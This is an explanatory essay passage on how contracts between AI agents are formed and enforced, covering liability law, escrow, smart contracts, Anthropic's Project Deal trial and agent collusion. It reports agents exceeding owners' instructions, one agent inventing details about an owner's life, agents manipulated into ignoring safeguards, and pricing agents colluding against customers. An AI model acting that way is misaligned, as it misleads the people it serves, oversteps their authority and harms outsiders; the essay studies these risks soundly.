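The deal can be legally valid even if nobody at the farm or the restaurant saw it. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, one state's version of a uniform US law, two programs can form a contract that no individual knew about or reviewed. The Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, has a similar rule and also covers contracts written in computer code. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024), but it binds nobody until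 a country enacts it.

To enforce a contract, someone has to keep a record of its terms. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms of agents' purchases and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them.

Even with a perfect record, a contract has gaps. The parties probably did not intend the farm to deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop, or the restaurant to pay for rotten peas, but their contract covers neither case. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's view, contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. The parties cannot think of everything, extra terms cost money to write and enforce, and an enforcer cannot verify some facts. A party may also avoid raising an issue on purpose. For example, a farm that knows its fields often flood may not ask for a flood clause, because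 asking would reveal this and weaken its position.

Software agents can help with only some of these problems. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect them to make it much cheaper to negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance. Cheaper drafting would lead to more detailed contracts, but it would not help an enforcer verify a hidden fact or give the farm a reason to mention the floods. Courts fill gaps in a contract with terms implied by law and custom, whereas a program can apply an exception only if somebody wrote it in advance.

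### Who has to pay

Suppose the restaurant's agent orders 1,000 pounds by mistake. Under the Model Law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The restaurant cannot escape this rule just because the result was unexpected. An optional article protects the restaurant if it could not reasonably have expected the order and the farm knew, or should have known, that the restaurant did not expect it. Under that article, an order for 1,000 pounds might stand, but an order for 100,000 pounds from a small restaurant probably would not.

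Some lawyers doubt that attribution extends this far. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. A UNCITRAL working paper acknowledges that an autonomous system's output may be difficult to trace to the will of a particular party. Payment records may not help either. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

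Courts have barely begun to deal with these questions. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant that shops on Amazon through its users' own accounts. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted an order against the assistant (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under anti-hacking law because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges relied partly on the assistant's use of the user's own machine, and they left open claims for breach of contract. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, quotes the court as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

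If the restaurant is liable, the farm has to be able to find it. A software agent is not a legal entity, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that US law cannot hold it responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each agent to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only in a dispute. Without such a link, an owner could abandon an agent that owes money and start another. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* similarly argues that reputation may not restrain agents that people can create and end at will.

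### Proving a breach and collecting the money

An enforcer also has to know whether the peas arrived and whether they were edible. This seriously limits smart contracts, which are programs that transfer money when certain conditions are met and run on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Chan and colleagues say that a smart contract cannot handle an agreement about physical conditions without a reliable digital connection to them. A scale at the restaurant's door could report the delivery's weight but not whether the peas were rotten, and the restaurant might tamper with the scale. The judge model in CT-Bench had a much easier task because it only had to compare a move on a board with a conversation.

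If the farm breaks the contract, there must be something to collect. One solution is escrow, where a third party holds money until both sides have done their part. Suppose the restaurant deposits its $200 and the farm deposits $60. If the peas do not arrive, the restaurant gets its $200 back and also receives the farm's $60. That covers the restaurant's loss, since the peas are worth $260 to it.

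This deposit gives the farm the right incentive. If another buyer offers $240, the farm would keep only $180 after losing its deposit, so it delivers to the restaurant for $200. If the other buyer offers $300, the farm breaks the contract and keeps $240. This also raises total welfare, because the peas go to someone who values them more and the restaurant is fully compensated. A larger deposit would prevent this breach too, unless the parties renegotiated.

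Deposits tie up money. A farm with 50 such deals open would have $3,000 locked away. A commitment built into the agent would avoid this, but it is easy to escape. Chan and colleagues note that if a commitment works by altering an agent's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the user can shut the agent down.

### Courts, escrow and self-executing code

| What the enforcer needs | Court | Escrow | Self-executing code |
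|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Can fill gaps from law and custom | Depends on the instructions to the holder | Runs only what the parties wrote |
| Evidence | Can hear witnesses and order inspections | Needs confirmation from the parties or an inspector | Needs data in digital form |
| Party | Must identify a person or company | Has the deposit, so identity matters less | Needs only an account |
| Assets | Can pursue whatever the owner has | Can take only the deposit | Can take only what the code controls |
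| Stake in the result | Judges should have none | The holder may favour a regular customer | Whoever wrote the code or supplies its data may have one |

Courts handle unexpected events best, but they are too expensive for small deals. If suing would cost the restaurant $300, it would not sue to recover $60. The farm can therefore ignore a threat to sue, which is the kind of empty threat that subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out. Escrow and code avoid this problem because they already control the money.

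Code enforces contracts best when every term concerns money that it can track and move. Chan and colleagues mention assurance contracts, like those on the fundraising site Kickstarter, where people pay for a project only if enough others pledge money. A program can count the pledges and refund them if they fall short. It does not have to check anything outside the ledger, unless the contract also requires the organisers to finish the project.

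Fast automatic payment is a disadvantage when an agent has made a mistake or somebody has tampered with the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that parties could agree to reverse a transaction if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into ignoring its safeguards. This would give a weaker agent some protection against a stronger one. But a refund cannot undo physical harm, and sellers may resist reversals because they make income less predictable. Users may also supervise their agents less carefully if they can undo mistakes.

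The enforcer's interests are a problem for every method. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the mediator was a trusted third party that did not play the game. Real intermediaries usually earn money from the people they check. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate. Shahidi and colleagues warn that an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer customers towards whatever benefits the platform. If the platform also settled disputes over those purchases, it would be judging the results of its own advice.

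### A market where agents traded for real owners

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then negotiated in ordinary language without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

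The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. Everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in two of them. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Stronger models got better terms:

| Measure | Advantage of Opus over Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
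| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The average price was about $20, so each price difference was 12% to 13% of a typical deal. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the fact that people who gave that instruction also set higher asking prices.

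The owners mostly did not notice the difference between the models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Only one market led to real exchanges, and everyone in it had Opus, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. People might look more closely at deals they had to pay for.

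Courts and escrow services generally act when somebody complains. In the laboratory studies, people protected themselves by rejecting low offers, even at a cost. An owner who has delegated the whole negotiation to an agent cannot reject an offer, and one who sees only the final price may not complain because they may not know that a better agent would have negotiated a better price.

Anthropic had already met nearly all of the requirements for enforcement, so the trial did not test it. The participants were colleagues who knew one another, the office chat system recorded every deal, and people inspected the goods when they met. Anthropic paid each person's $100 budget as a gift card afterwards, adjusted for what they had bought and sold, so it could collect every debt without asking. Even so, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another conversation included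 invented details about an owner's life, which could lead to a dispute if a stranger relied on them.

The West Virginia statute already lets software agents form contracts, so *Project Deal* goes too far when it states that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". But the law has not settled who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions or causes harm. According to Shahidi and colleagues, it is still disputed whether the user or the developer should be liable. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms that businesses could adopt, but the European Law Institute had not yet approved their May 2026 draft.

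### When an agreement harms outsiders

A perfectly enforced contract can benefit everyone who signs it and still hurt people who do not. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which several buyers' agents agree never to pay suppliers more than a set amount. The companies using these agents could face an antitrust investigation and a dispute with their AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

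Sellers can do the same to their customers. Suppose two sellers offer an identical product that costs them $4 per unit, and each must charge either $6 or $7. There are 20 customers who each want one unit. Two of them would pay at most $1, two at most $2, and so on up to $10. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally if the prices match. The sellers' profits are:

| | Column charges $7 | Column charges $6 |
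|---|---|---|
| **Row charges $7** | 12, 12 | 0, 20 |
| **Row charges $6** | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means charging $7. If both sellers cooperate, their combined profit rises by $4, from $20 to $24, but the customers' gains from buying fall by $8, from $20 to $12.

Without a contract, the sellers can sustain the high price only if they interact repeatedly. Under grim trigger, this requires a discount factor of at least 0.8. If an enforceable contract makes a seller who charges $6 pay the other seller $11, charging $7 is dominant even in a single round. Contracts therefore make collusion easier for the same reason that they make other cooperation easier.

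The theorem that contracts maximise welfare does not apply here, because the customers do not sign. If they had to sign, they would refuse unless they were paid at least $8, which is more than the sellers gain. Real contracts rarely require the consent of everyone they affect. Chan and colleagues warn that better cooperation between agents could harm outsiders, such as people who are less able to use the technology.

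Secret cartels take effort to negotiate and police, especially when there are many sellers, and this helps protect customers. AI agents that can bargain with hundreds of others at once would reduce that effort, which may leave customers less protected. Agents can also harm outsiders without any agreement. For example, job applicants can use AI to send so many applications that employers struggle to pick the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that charging for such actions could help, and point to a service that lets websites charge AI agents for visiting them.

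A ban on collusive contracts would not end collusion, because learning agents may not need a contract to collude. In the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and three co-authors, Q-learning sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and punished each other for price cuts. Shahidi and colleagues expect pricing agents to raise similar problems.

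A written price-fixing contract is easier to detect than collusion without one. It states the fixed price and the penalty for undercutting it, and if the agents' identities are on record, it also shows whose agents agreed to it. Investigators who have only a series of high prices must work out whether the sellers colluded or faced high costs. A court would refuse to enforce a price-fixing agreement, but self-executing code would keep collecting the penalty until somebody stopped it. Colluding sellers would therefore prefer code that the authorities cannot read or trace to its owners. The records and identity checks that make lawful contracts enforceable would make this secrecy harder, but sellers whose agents can collude without a contract would leave no agreement to find.
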